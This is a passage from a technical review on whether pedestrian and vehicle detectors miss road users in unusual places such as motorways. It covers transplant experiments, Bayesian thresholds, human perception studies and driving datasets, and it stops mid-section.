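Leaving the inserted object out of the error count does not fully answer the objection about editing, because the object's cut edge could disturb the detection of a cyclist next to it. This could explain why errors are more common when objects are inserted close to existing ones, but so could the mixing of features from neighbouring objects. A useful control would be to paste in a piece of empty road cut to the outline of a car. If the detector missed the cyclist just as often, the edge would be the likely cause.

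### Controls in the main studies

The table lists the controls in the main transplant and removal studies that bear on the editing.

| Study | Control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, transplants | Copied objects within one picture | Hard edges |
| Wang and Su, insertions | Ignored the inserted object's own box | Edges that disturb neighbouring objects |
| Mütze and colleagues, generated objects | Compared misses of real and generated objects in the same scenes | Size and appearance of objects painted elsewhere |
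| Shetty and colleagues, removed objects | Erased many other classes; compared unedited pictures with and without cars | Different scenes in the unedited pictures |
| Son and colleagues, hidden road | Hid the road inside the network, not in the photograph | Loss of the vehicle's own features near its outline |
| Son and colleagues, new backgrounds | Repeated the test with new random backgrounds | Cut edges and missing shadows |
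| Zlotnikov and colleagues, new backgrounds | Used plain backgrounds and unedited photographs | Light and clutter in natural backgrounds |
| Ma and colleagues, painted crosswalks | Pasted people back on plain-coloured crosswalks | Harm too small to lower a perfect recall |
| Theodoridis and colleagues, rendered hazards | Ran a separate detector; used real stationary vehicles | Distant road users and implausible places |

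None of these studies ran all four conditions of the worked example on road users. The losses that Son and colleagues found on random backgrounds are especially open to the objection that the image editing caused some of them, because every repetition of their test has the same cut edges and missing shadows.

When Zlotnikov and colleagues pasted objects onto plain-coloured backgrounds, most of the detectors missed only slightly more of them, even though the objects had been cut out and had lost their surroundings. Cutting alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the much larger increases in misses on natural backgrounds. But the editing could still cause more misses in a natural scene, because an outline is easy to see against a plain colour, and wrong lighting is only noticeable if there is a scene to compare it with.

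### Insertion tools from 2026

Newer tools paint objects into driving scenes more convincingly, but they bring problems of their own. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation*, tested several on street images from BDD100K, with requests for one to five new objects. Two general image editors were off by an average of 5.5 and 7.8 objects. The researchers' own tool, SceneP2F, was off by 1.9. (They counted the new objects with a detector, so some of these errors may be the detector's.)

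General editors may also alter existing objects. If a researcher asks for one pedestrian on a motorway and the editor adds several vehicles too, the researcher can no longer use the picture to isolate the effect of moving one person. SceneP2F changes less of the original picture, but it predicts an object's size less reliably than its position, and it sometimes paints only part of a very small object.

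Generated objects may also fail to fill the box intended for them, a problem that *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) addresses. In its system, one model picks a place, an image editor draws the object, and another model finds where the object ended up and fits a new box to it. The system then checks the geometry and whether the pixels in each box have changed. Refitting the boxes in this way for the robots of Mütze and colleagues would prevent a correct detection from counting as a miss just because the robot came out too small.

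Both systems use the layout of the scene to choose suitable places for objects, so they produce plausible scenes better than implausible ones. Buburuzan and colleagues report that their generator can fail when an object doesn't suit its location, such as a truck on the pavement. It also turned a horse into a brown car, because its training had covered only a narrow range of road objects. Image generators can therefore depend on context too. If one produces a blurred or incomplete person on a motorway, a detector may miss the person because of the poor image rather than the unusual location.

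Rendering a 3D model avoids this problem because the scene does not influence the person's shape, as it can when a generator draws the person. The software of Theodoridis and colleagues also checks that nothing outside the object and its shadow has changed. With some adaptation, it could put the same pedestrian on a sidewalk and in a motorway lane, at the same distance from the camera. The pedestrian would still lack a cast shadow in sunshine, since the software renders only the soft shadow where the feet touch the ground.

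## When does using the surroundings help, and when does it do harm?

A detector that is less likely to detect a pedestrian on a motorway than on a sidewalk may be doing what any good observer would do. People are rare on motorways, so a dark upright shape in a lane is more likely to be something else, and an observer who ignored this would make more mistakes overall. The opposing view is that relying on the surroundings is a shortcut that fails in the places where missing a pedestrian is most dangerous. Probability theory helps show when each view is right.

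### The same figure in two places

Suppose a detector has picked out a region that may or may not contain a pedestrian. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change a belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after looking = likelihood ratio × odds before looking.

The likelihood ratio for a blurry figure is the probability that a pedestrian would look like that, divided by the probability that something else would. Suppose it is 20. On a sidewalk, one image region in five contains a pedestrian, so the prior odds, which don't take the figure's appearance into account, are 1 to 4. In a motorway lane, they are 1 to 400.

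| | Sidewalk | Motorway lane |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of a pedestrian | 1 to 4 | 1 to 400 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 20 |
| Odds after looking | 5 to 1 | 1 to 20 |
| Probability of a pedestrian | 0.83 | 0.05 |

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detector reports the person on the sidewalk and misses the one on the motorway, although their pixels are identical. If the prior odds are right, the inference is sound, because 20 out of 21 figures that look like this in motorway lanes are not people.

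The place matters much less when the person is easy to see. With a likelihood ratio of 20,000, the odds that a person is on the motorway are 50 to 1, a probability of 0.98. So in unusual places, a detector that uses the surroundings correctly should miss mostly road users who are faint, small or half-hidden. When Son and colleagues suppressed the road, the losses were larger for small vehicles, which fits this pattern. A detector that misses a large, clear pedestrian is giving the place too much weight.

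In a transplant experiment, even a detector with perfectly correct expectations about real roads will do badly on faint images of people on motorways, because the researchers decide how many people appear there.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, staying silent has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and reporting one has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Reporting is therefore the better choice when

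p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the general problem of making decisions when errors carry different penalties. If the penalty for a miss is 100 times that for a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.01, and the detector should report the person on the motorway after all. In this example, reporting is worthwhile whenever the penalty for a miss is more than 20 times that for a false alarm.

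Pedestrians may be rarer in one setting than another, but the greater harm of missing one there can offset this. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best decision rule depends on rarity and harm only through a single ratio, which for pedestrians is the prior odds multiplied by the harm of a miss relative to that of a false alarm. The prior odds are 100 times lower on the motorway than on the sidewalk. If the relative harm of a miss is also 100 times greater on the motorway, the detector should require no more evidence there.

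With the lower threshold, the detector would raise 20 false alarms for every real pedestrian when figures are as blurry as this one, and braking hard for a false alarm on a motorway is dangerous too. A less risky response, such as slowing slightly while the camera gets a better view, would justify a lower threshold than an emergency stop would.

A low threshold also helps only if the detector's scores behave like probabilities and the detector draws a box around the object. Many of the objects that Zlotnikov and colleagues pasted onto unsuitable backgrounds got no box.

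### When the expectation is wrong

The argument for using context assumes that the prior odds are right, but a detector learns them from its training data, which may understate how often people stand in lanes. Suppose the true odds on motorways are 1 to 40, but the detector has learned 1 to 400 because its recordings contain few breakdowns. The true probability that the blurry figure is a person is 0.33, while the detector's estimate is 0.05. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for reporting a person is 0.09, so the detector misses the figure only because its prior is wrong.

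Even when the prior odds of meeting a person are right for motorways in general, they can also be wrong for the scene ahead. A stationary car with an open door makes a person in the lane far more likely. A detector that has learned only that people don't appear on motorways would benefit from using more of the context, including the car.

Counting the same context twice does even more damage. Crash barriers and wide lanes both indicate a motorway, so once the detector has allowed for one, the other adds little information. Suppose that together they should lower the prior odds of a pedestrian by a factor of 100, from 1:4 to 1:400. If the detector applies this factor once for each, the odds fall to 1:40,000. The clear pedestrian with a likelihood ratio of 20,000 then gets a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.98, and the detector misses someone in plain view. Training does little to correct this,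 because pictures of people on motorways are rare.

Clearly visible road users in unusual places are therefore the best test of whether a detector uses context properly. Theodoridis and colleagues rendered clearly visible pedestrians, but did not put them in very unusual places.

### How much the surroundings help

Jamali and colleagues' review recommends using context for objects that are small, blurred or partly hidden, and also lists objects out of context as a difficulty for detectors. Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019), in *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, measured the benefit for cars and people. They showed volunteers scenes without cars or people and asked how likely each was to appear there later, where, and how large it would be. The volunteers agreed closely. When the researchers split them into two groups, the groups' average likelihood ratings had a correlation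 of 0.94 for cars and 0.87 for people.

Katti and colleagues then trained a model to predict these ratings from a scene's coarse layout, so that volunteers didn't have to rate new pictures. A simple classifier combined the predicted ratings with a neural network's confidence to decide whether a picture contained a car or a person.

| Accuracy (%) | Network alone | With human expectations |
|---|---|---|
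| Faster R-CNN, cars | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, people | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| AlexNet, cars | 83.5 | 87.1 |
| AlexNet, people | 73.4 | 77.1 |

These results are for the kinds of scene that the volunteers had rated. An earlier version of the study, *Deep neural networks can be improved using human-derived contextual expectations* (Katti, Peelen and Arun, 2016), reports gains of only 0.3 to 1.9 points on a wider range of scenes. It also reports that Faster R-CNN alone missed the cars in 126 pictures but falsely detected a car in only 8. A network that misses cars so much more often than it falsely detects them could improve a lot by accepting weaker evidence in places where cars are likely.

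The combined system improved because it accepted weak evidence in likely scenes, which recovered small and distant cars and people, and rejected strong evidence in unlikely scenes, such as a box-like shape on an abbey tower. Rejecting strong evidence of a person on a motorway could be fatal. Katti and colleagues found that signs and cables, which are common along highways, raised the expected likelihood of cars and lowered that of people. The system would therefore need stronger evidence to detect a person under a motorway sign than one beside a bench. Such a system could still score higher because most of the test pictures were ordinary.

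Barnea and Ben-Shahar calculated the most that a detector could gain from perfect information about which other objects are in the picture and where. Suppose ten pedestrian boxes have the same confidence and five are correct. If four of the five boxes near another pedestrian are correct, but only one of the other five, ranking the first group higher improves AP. If about half of each group is correct, the information doesn't help. The researchers tested many such facts about the other objects, alone and in pairs, and kept the best for each class.

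Using the surroundings could improve SSD, an older detector, by at most 0.7 AP points for cars, 1.8 for pedestrians and 1.6 for cyclists on KITTI road scenes. The limit was higher for some everyday objects in COCO, such as suitcases (5.5 points).

Context helps little in rejecting badly placed boxes, which is one reason the gains are so small. A box that cuts off a pedestrian's legs has the same neighbours as one that fits, so context that supports the good box also supports the bad one. On KITTI, the best contextual fact distinguished correct boxes from badly placed ones only 54% to 57% of the time, and from background 61% to 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. When Barnea and Ben-Shahar required an IoU of 0.75 instead of 0.5, the possible gain for pedestrians fell from 1.8 points to 1.0.

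These limits apply to context added to a finished detector, which may already have learned much of the same information from the pixels around each object. They also don't cover the type of scene or the road surface. The small gains therefore show only that relations between objects could add little to SSD's performance on ordinary roads, not that detectors make little use of context.

### People also do worse in strange surroundings

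Zhang and colleagues tested whether people can ignore an object's surroundings when they need to. If they could, a detector's failure to do so would look like a defect. The experiments used COCO photographs and 55 kinds of object, with 80 people in each experiment. A box marked where the object would be, then the picture appeared, for 200 milliseconds in most experiments, and the participant typed one word for the object.

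When participants saw only the contents of the box, they named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole picture multiplied their accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but only by 1.1 for the largest, roughly as expected from Bayes' rule. Moderately blurred surroundings still helped. Surroundings replaced with a texture that had similar low-level statistics but no recognisable content made accuracy slightly lower than with the box alone, so people seem to need the layout or meaning of the scene.

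People can learn such expectations just by looking. In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022) replaced household objects in videos of virtual homes with unfamiliar shapes. After watching 40 short, unlabeled clips, participants did better than chance at guessing which shape a black box was hiding. They were still wrong much of the time, so the surroundings alone are fairly weak evidence of what an object is.

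In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested several kinds of strangeness separately. They made 15,773 pictures of 36 kinds of household object in a 3D simulator. Some objects floated 25 centimetres above their usual place, some were two to four times their normal size, and some were in an unlikely place, such as a microwave in a bathroom. Others both floated and were in the wrong room, or had only grey or noise around them. As in the earlier experiments, participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and typed a word.

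Each violation lowered accuracy. For small objects, accuracy was slightly lower when the object floated than when it had no surroundings, and much lower when it floated in the wrong room. Enlarging an object also made it harder to name, although large objects are normally easier.

Bomatter and colleagues also report accuracies for real photographs from experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who pasted some objects into other scenes. The Faster R-CNN in this comparison received the object's location, so it only had to choose the label.

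| Correctly named (%) | Original photograph | Contents of the box only | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into an unfitting scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, smallest objects | 56.0 | 10.1 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| People, largest objects | 88.7 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 59.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, smallest objects | 24.9 | 7.2 | 10.9 | 5.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, largest objects | 71.5 | 64.6 | 64.3 | 55.0 |

For the largest objects, people were 11.7 points less accurate when the scene did not fit the object than when it did, and Faster R-CNN was 9.3 points less accurate. People were therefore no better than the detector at ignoring the wrong scene. Moving an object from its original picture into another fitting scene lowered people's accuracy even more, by 18 points, probably because of unnatural edges, wrong sizes and the loss of clues specific to the original picture.

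Absolute scores are harder to compare, because people could type any word while the network chose from a fixed list. Results from a 200-millisecond glimpse are also weak evidence of how a driver would perform when watching someone walk along the road for several seconds.

Bomatter and colleagues built a network, CRTNet, that is meant to use the scene only when it needs to. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its surroundings, and combines them as

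final prediction = c × (object alone) + (1 − c) × (object and surroundings),

where c is its estimated confidence in the prediction from the object alone. A clear pedestrian should therefore get a high c, which makes the motorway nearly irrelevant. CRTNet was much more accurate than Faster R-CNN, but its accuracy on the largest objects still fell from 87.7% in fitting scenes to 66.4% in unfitting ones. The formula can't prevent such errors if c is too low for a clear object in a strange place, or if the object-only prediction is itself wrong.

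People and detectors seem to handle objects of the wrong size differently. Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) found in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* that people searching a scene often miss an object that is far too large for it, even when they look straight at it. The neural networks they tested did not have this problem, and the detectors of Zlotnikov and colleagues also missed slightly fewer objects after enlargement. Eckstein and colleagues regard people's misses as a side effect of a useful strategy, since ignoring things of the wrong size helps people dismiss distractors.

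Rarity alone makes drivers miss more hazards, even in ordinary places. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined data from earlier experiments in which licensed drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether there was a hazard. Half the clips contained a hazard in one session, and only 4% in another. When drivers received feedback after every clip, their miss rate was 32 percentage points higher in the low-hazard session for the mildest quarter of hazards, and 12 points higher for the most dangerous quarter.

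Song and Wolfe attribute the extra misses mainly to drivers demanding more evidence when hazards are rare, as a lower prior requires. Some of the misses may have been slips of the finger, since the increase in misses for the most dangerous hazards halved to 6 points in an experiment where drivers could correct their answers. But if missing a dangerous hazard is bad enough, drivers should not demand more evidence just because such hazards are rare. So a detector that behaves like a person could still be a poor one for a car.

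### Vision-language models in incongruous scenes

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures in words. They are trained on far more varied data than street detectors, so they might be better at handling objects in unusual surroundings.

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) asked several open models to name the object in a marked part of a picture. They began with COCO photographs without people or animals and had an image generator replace one object with something that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. The models named about 80% of the original objects correctly, about 50% of the well-fitting replacements, and about 40% of the moderately and badly fitting ones.

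As a control, the researchers also replaced some objects with newly generated ones of the same kind, such as a laptop with another laptop. Accuracy stayed at about 80%, so inpainting alone did not cause the drop. Poor fit can't explain most of the drop either, because accuracy fell by 30 points even when the replacements fit the scene well. The replacements came from a different list of objects, and many may have been harder to name. Only the further drop of about 10 points with poorly fitting replacements is clearly related to the scene.

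Hiding parts of the picture shows more directly how the models use the surroundings. When Merlo and colleagues covered the object with moderate noise, the models still named about half of the original objects but almost none of the replacements. When they covered the surroundings instead, the models got better at naming objects that fit the scene badly, and improved further as the noise increased. An office scene can therefore help a model recognise an obscured laptop but make it harder to name something that doesn't belong there.

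Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked models whether an object was in a picture. In a small 50-question test, they kept the same pictures but changed which object they asked about. For a picture of a baseball field, for example, instead of asking about a baseball bat, they asked about a vehicle that was in the picture. For other pictures, they asked about an object that would have fitted the scene but was missing. The F1 score, averaged over "yes" and "no" questions, fell from 96–100 to about 60 for all four models, including GPT-5, while guessing would give about 50.

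Li and colleagues conclude that low-level visual difficulty cannot explain the fall, because the pictures are the same. But the objects differ, and a vehicle behind a baseball field may be smaller or more hidden than the bat.

Their full benchmark has 2,000 questions. To find unexpected objects, they gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects in a picture and asked whether each smaller object was likely to be there too. They kept the ones it rated unlikely. For questions whose correct answer is "no", they chose absent objects that an image-matching model rated a good fit for a similar picture.

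Since this method selects smaller objects, size could explain the low scores. Li and colleagues therefore compared recall on objects of similar size in the new benchmark and in an older one, POPE, whose objects suit their scenes better. GPT-5's recall fell from 94% on POPE to 84% on the new benchmark for large objects, and from 78% to 68% for small ones, a loss of about 10 points in both cases. If the models used context only to make up for poor visibility, the loss would probably be smaller for large objects. Some of the loss for large objects could still come from ones that are partly hidden and therefore hard to see.

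The benchmark also includes the detector Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro. With a threshold of 0.25, it reported 92% of the objects that were present but also 45% of those that were absent. GPT-5 reported 71% of the present objects and 11% of the absent ones. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, as here, GPT-5 makes fewer errors in total, but Grounding DINO is the better choice if a miss is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Real streets contain far more places without a pedestrian than with one, so this ratio would have to be much higher there for Grounding DINO to be preferable.

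Training on incongruous scenes helped somewhat. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, the model with the best F1 score, on 600 similar questions about other pictures, rewarding correct answers. Its F1 score rose from 79.6 to 82.8. Most of the improvement came from questions about absent objects, where the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 90%. For objects that were present but unexpected, comparable to a pedestrian on a motorway, the share rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%.

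## Are real people and vehicles in unusual places missed more often?

A photograph of a real person on a motorway has no cut edges, and its light and shadows are right. If detectors also miss such people more often, image editing cannot be the reason. Two results from unedited photographs suggest that context affects accuracy. Detectors missed more COCO objects in the least suitable scenes, and a segmentation model labelled roads and sidewalks less accurately in pictures without cars. But neither result is about road users in unusual places, and photographs of those are hard to find.

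### How rare they are

Kalatian and Farooq (2021), in *A context-aware pedestrian trajectory prediction framework for automated vehicles*, searched four public driving datasets for people crossing between intersections, away from any signal, which is a fairly mild example of an unusual place. They were predicting where pedestrians would walk, not testing detectors, but their search gives a good idea of how few such cases there are.

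Seven filters identified crossings in three of the datasets. The pedestrian had to be in front of the car, appear on both its left and its right during the scene, be moving, walk at an angle of 45 to 135 degrees to the car's path, come within 50 metres, and cross that path. The car had to drive fairly straight, because people on a sidewalk also pass in front of a car that is turning a corner. The fourth dataset, PIE, already has crossing labels.

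| Dataset | Searched | Candidates | Mid-block crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | 350 scenes | 20 | 0 |
| nuScenes | 8,143 pedestrians | 200 | No final count |
| Waymo | 23,056 pedestrians | 55 | No final count |
| PIE | 1,842 pedestrians | 517 | 47 |

In the Lyft data, the distance limit reduced the number of candidates from 137 to 20. Kalatian and Farooq watched those 20 and found no mid-block crossings. Some of the 200 candidates in nuScenes were people in parking lots or private driveways.

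The filters also exclude some of the most unusual cases, such as someone standing in a lane beside a broken-down car, who isn't moving, or someone walking along the hard shoulder, who moves parallel to the traffic. The counts are therefore a guide to the rarity of mid-block crossings, not to that of unusual placements in general.

Suppose a detector misses 5 of the people in PIE's 47 crossings. Its miss rate is 10.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 23%. If the same detector misses 5% of ordinary pedestrians, the result is compatible with both no difference and a fourfold increase.

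A researcher would need about 200 crossings to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% miss rate from a 5% one, even if the ordinary rate were known exactly. PIE has 47 crossings in about six hours of driving, so collecting 200 at that rate would take about 25 hours. Each crossing fills many video frames, but consecutive frames of one person are nearly identical, so they add little information.

### Precarious pedestrians

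One way to get more cases is to use photographs from outside driving datasets. Huang and Ramanan (2017), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, searched Google Images and Baidu Images for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider". They added some pictures from an existing dataset of human poses and called the resulting set of 951 images Precarious Pedestrians. The pictures show children running on the road, people tripping, motorcyclists making dangerous manoeuvres, and people looking at their phones while crossing. Half were for training and half for testing.

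Huang and Ramanan tested six detectors on precarious pedestrians. The detectors had been trained on Caltech, a dataset of ordinary pedestrians filmed from a car. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per ten pictures, RPN/BF, apparently the best pedestrian detector of the time, missed 54.5% of the precarious pedestrians. Their own detector, RPN+, missed 58.8%, although it would have ranked sixth of 68 on Caltech's own test.

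It is unclear how much of this is due to where the people are. The web pictures come from many cameras and show more people per image than Caltech does, with a larger share of cyclists and motorcyclists. Many of the people are also in odd poses, and some, such as a person texting on a crosswalk, are in ordinary places. A useful control would have been pictures of ordinary pedestrians from the same search engines. If the detectors had missed half of those pedestrians too, the change of camera and picture style would be the more likely cause.

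Training on more varied pictures helped. Huang and Ramanan rendered 3D people, cyclists and skateboarders at random positions in front of random outdoor backgrounds, then used a second network to pick the renderings that looked most like the real precarious pictures. RPN+ missed 72.4% of the people after training on the real precarious pictures alone, but 42.5% after training on the renderings as well. The renderings varied both pose and place, so this doesn't show which of the two helped.

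The retrained detector did poorly on Caltech, which Huang and Ramanan attribute to the different sizes and shapes of the boxes. Body shape, at least, seems to matter a lot.

### People in orchards

*Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence on pose. The team, mostly from the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), filmed eleven people from a tractor in an orange grove and from a pickup truck in an apple orchard, and labelled 76,662 images. An orchard would be an unusual place for a detector trained on streets, but the team retrained every detector on orchard images, so the study doesn't test detectors in an unfamiliar setting.

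Their score, an average detection rate, is recall averaged over IoU cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7 and over several strict limits on false alarms. RPN+BF is the detector that Huang and Ramanan call RPN/BF. MS-CNN was a leading detector on KITTI, and MFC is the team's own detector.

| Average detection rate (%) | RPN+BF | MS-CNN | MFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical poses | 48.8 | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| Unusual poses | 14.0 | 19.1 | 41.1 |
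| Small people, any pose | 15.7 | 30.3 | 47.6 |

The unusual poses were falling (performed by a mannequin), lying on the ground and standing on a ladder. The orchards were the same in both rows, yet RPN+BF's detection rate was more than two-thirds lower for the unusual poses. If a detector misses real people lying on a motorway, the motorway may therefore contribute little to the failure. Part of the drop probably occurs because unusual poses were rare in training, making up only about a seventeenth of the orange images and a sixth of the apple images.

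MFC uses the surroundings heavily. For the smallest people, about 99% of the window it examines is background. It was the best of the three detectors on small people, as expected, and also on people in unusual poses. Heavy use of context therefore does not necessarily make a detector worse at finding people who look unusual. Pezzementi and colleagues attribute MFC's advantage on unusual poses to its separate templates for differently shaped bodies.

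They also trained MFC on one orchard and tested it in the other, which is closer to a test of place.

| Average detection rate (%) | Tested on orange images | Tested on apple images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on orange images | 52.0 | 43.4 |
| Trained on apple images | 41.9 | 61.1 |

On the apple images, the detector trained only on orange trees scored almost 18 points lower than the one trained on apple trees. Harder pictures can't explain the gap, because both detectors were tested on the same images. A shortage of training data can't explain it either, because the orange training set was larger.

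Pose explains part of the 18-point loss. The orange-trained detector scored 13.0% on unusual poses, compared with 37.6% for the apple-trained one. If a sixth of the apple test images show such poses, this accounts for about 4 of the 18 points. The vehicle, the camera's height and the people's clothes also differed between the orchards, but some of the remaining loss probably comes from the unfamiliar background. The result is therefore the best evidence from either 2017 study that new surroundings make real people harder to detect. But a person is as plausible under an apple tree as under an orange tree, so the result concerns unfamiliar scenery rather than unlikely places.

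### Contextual anomalies

In automated driving research, a "corner case" is a situation that deviates from normal traffic. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts corner cases into five levels, from faulty pixels to scenarios that unfold over several video frames. At the level of a single scene, a known object in an unusual location is a "contextual anomaly". The paper's examples are a tree that a storm has blown onto the street, traffic cones around an oil spill that is no longer visible, and a car parked on the sidewalk.

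Some misplaced road users fall outside this category. Someone suddenly stepping into the road from behind a trailer is an "anomalous scenario", and a person on crutches is an object-level anomaly. A motorcyclist lying on a motorway after a crash could fit all three descriptions. Anyone searching a dataset for road users in unusual places would therefore have to look under several headings.

Detecting a corner case also differs from detecting a road user, because it means identifying a situation as abnormal. A system could flag a scene as abnormal and still return no box for the pedestrian in it, while a detector could draw a perfect box around the pedestrian without flagging anything unusual.

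Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that lists of examples ignore what a model has been trained on. One earlier paper counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, for instance, although some cars now on sale drive themselves only in traffic jams. They propose that an image x with labels y is a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the training data. A pedestrian in the middle of the road then stops being a corner case once the training data contains enough of them.

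Schmidt and colleagues add that a known object in an odd place behaves like an unknown object if the model depends on location, and is not a corner case if the model does not. Transplant experiments try to measure this difference. But the remark does not fit well with the formula, which depends only on the data. A pedestrian on a motorway is equally rare in a training set whichever model someone trains on it.

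They distinguish images with a new kind of object from images that are unusual as a whole, such as foggy ones. The pedestrian on the motorway fits neither category, because people and motorways can both be common in the training images while the combination is rare. Suppose half of the images contain people and a tenth show motorways, but only one in 100,000 shows a person on a motorway.

Schmidt and colleagues' method for spotting unusual images might well miss a pedestrian in an unusual place, because the best versions average a network's features over the whole picture, and one pedestrian usually fills very little of it. They tested their methods on fog, rain, other countries, sensor faults and unfamiliar objects, but not on familiar road users in unfamiliar places.

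### Newer datasets

Several datasets from 2025 and 2026 contain rarer situations, though many test something other than detection. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) presents *DashBench*, a set of 1,709 real dashcam clips of hazards. In 67 of them, a car, motorbike, bus or truck is driving against the traffic. The researchers asked 25 models to describe each clip, and a separate language model judged whether the description matched the event. The table shows some results for Qwen3-VL 8B, one of the better open models in the test.

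| Event | Clips | Correct descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal hazard | 12 | 63.3 |
| Pedestrian hazard | 23 | 29.6 |
| Motorbike falls down | 45 | 29.3 |
| Vehicle drives against the traffic | 67 | 2.4 |

(The last figure is an average over the four vehicle types, weighted by the number of clips.)

This does not mean that a detector would miss 98% of wrong-way vehicles, because a detector only has to draw a box around the car. The models got no credit for mentioning a car ahead unless they also identified its direction. An animal on the road looks odd in any single frame, but a wrong-way car can look like ordinary traffic until it has moved, and the models received only 16 frames per clip, or about one every half second.

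GPT-5 from August 2025, the best model in the test, flagged 97.8% of the clips as unusual or dangerous but explained the event correctly in only 46.5%. The 97.8% figure is not very informative, because every clip shows a hazard and a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%.

*HighwayVerse* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) is another new dataset of real highways, but it is mainly about the road itself. It contains 14,143 records collected during six months of routine inspections of pavements, guardrails, drainage and other infrastructure. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about what is wrong and how to fix it. Inspectors also drew a box around the target in each of the 6,463 drone records, so researchers could measure a detector's recall on any road users among the targets. They would need drone pictures of people on ordinary sidewalks for comparison, since a detector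 trained on street images may miss people simply because they are seen from above.

*Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) presents recordings from fixed roadside cameras of ten real crashes on the A9 motorway near Munich, including one in which a vehicle overturns. The recordings contain 294,924 labelled boxes in 48,144 frames, and *Enhancing Highway Safety* (2025), which describes the same recordings, lists pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles among the ten classes. But for estimating how often a detector misses crashed vehicles, the sample size is closer to the ten crashes than to the 48,144 frames. An overturned vehicle also shows its roof or underside, so its appearance changes along with its situation, as with the people lying in the orchards.

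A label such as "long-tail" is weak evidence that a scenario has road users in unusual places. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces 1,000 nine-second long-tail scenarios, some with accidents or road closures. Others are included for night driving, overtaking or lane changes, and the other road users in those scenes may all be in their usual places.

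Benchmarks for road anomalies can deliberately leave out people and vehicles in unusual places. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, describes one whose creators removed images in which the anomaly was a bike or a child. This makes sense for a test of unknown objects, but a test of context dependence needs images like that of a child sitting in the road.

### What a decisive comparison would need

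People in unusual places also tend to look different, so more pictures alone would not show whether the place is why detectors miss them. Someone on a motorway may be wearing a reflective vest and crouching beside a wheel. A fair comparison would use the same camera in usual and unusual places and match people on size in pixels, pose, clothing and how much of them is visible. It should also match how strongly they stand out from the background. That is part of the context too, but without matching it, the comparison couldn't distinguish people missed because they blend in from people missed because they are somewhere unlikely.

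The way researchers find the pictures also affects the measured miss rate. If they search recordings with a detector, they leave out the people it missed, so the rate comes out too low. Crash footage could make the rate too high, because poor visibility contributes to crashes.

A mid-block crossing is a natural version of a transplant, because the same person, in the same clothes, is on the sidewalk in one frame and in the lane a few seconds later. Researchers could compare frames in which the person is about the same size. *ExceptionDrive* provides a similar control through 3,181 pairs of pictures, edited to show a scene with and without a hazard.

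PIE's 47 crossings would still be too few. Suppose the detector misses five people in the lane but not on the sidewalk, and one on the sidewalk but not in the lane. If location made no difference, six such cases would still split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. With ten times as many crossings and the same proportions, the split would be 50 to 10, which would almost never happen by chance.

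A crossing changes the surface under the person but not the type of scene. Researchers could stage pictures on motorways, as Pezzementi and colleagues did in the orchards, where each person went through a fixed set of positions and poses in the same outfit. Volunteers could stand on a closed motorway and on a city street, at the same distances from the same camera. Pictures of a few hundred volunteers would be much more informative than thousands of pictures of eleven people.

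Even a clear difference between the two places could be caused by something other than learned expectations, such as glare from the wide road surface. It would help to test a second detector trained on the same data plus many pictures of people on motorways, provided that adding other pictures of people did not improve its results there as much. If only the first detector did worse on the motorway, the cause would most likely be what it had learned about where people appear.

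## What does a context-dependent detector mean for a vehicle on the road?

A vehicle can miss a pedestrian in one camera image and still avoid a collision. The camera takes many images per second, a tracker links the detections over time, and many automated vehicles also have lidar and radar. Other software then predicts where each road user will go, and the vehicle brakes if that path crosses its own. Any of these steps can make up for a miss, unless it fails for the same reason as the detector.

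### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 30% of frames on average, and the vehicle will hit someone if the detector misses them in ten frames in a row. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

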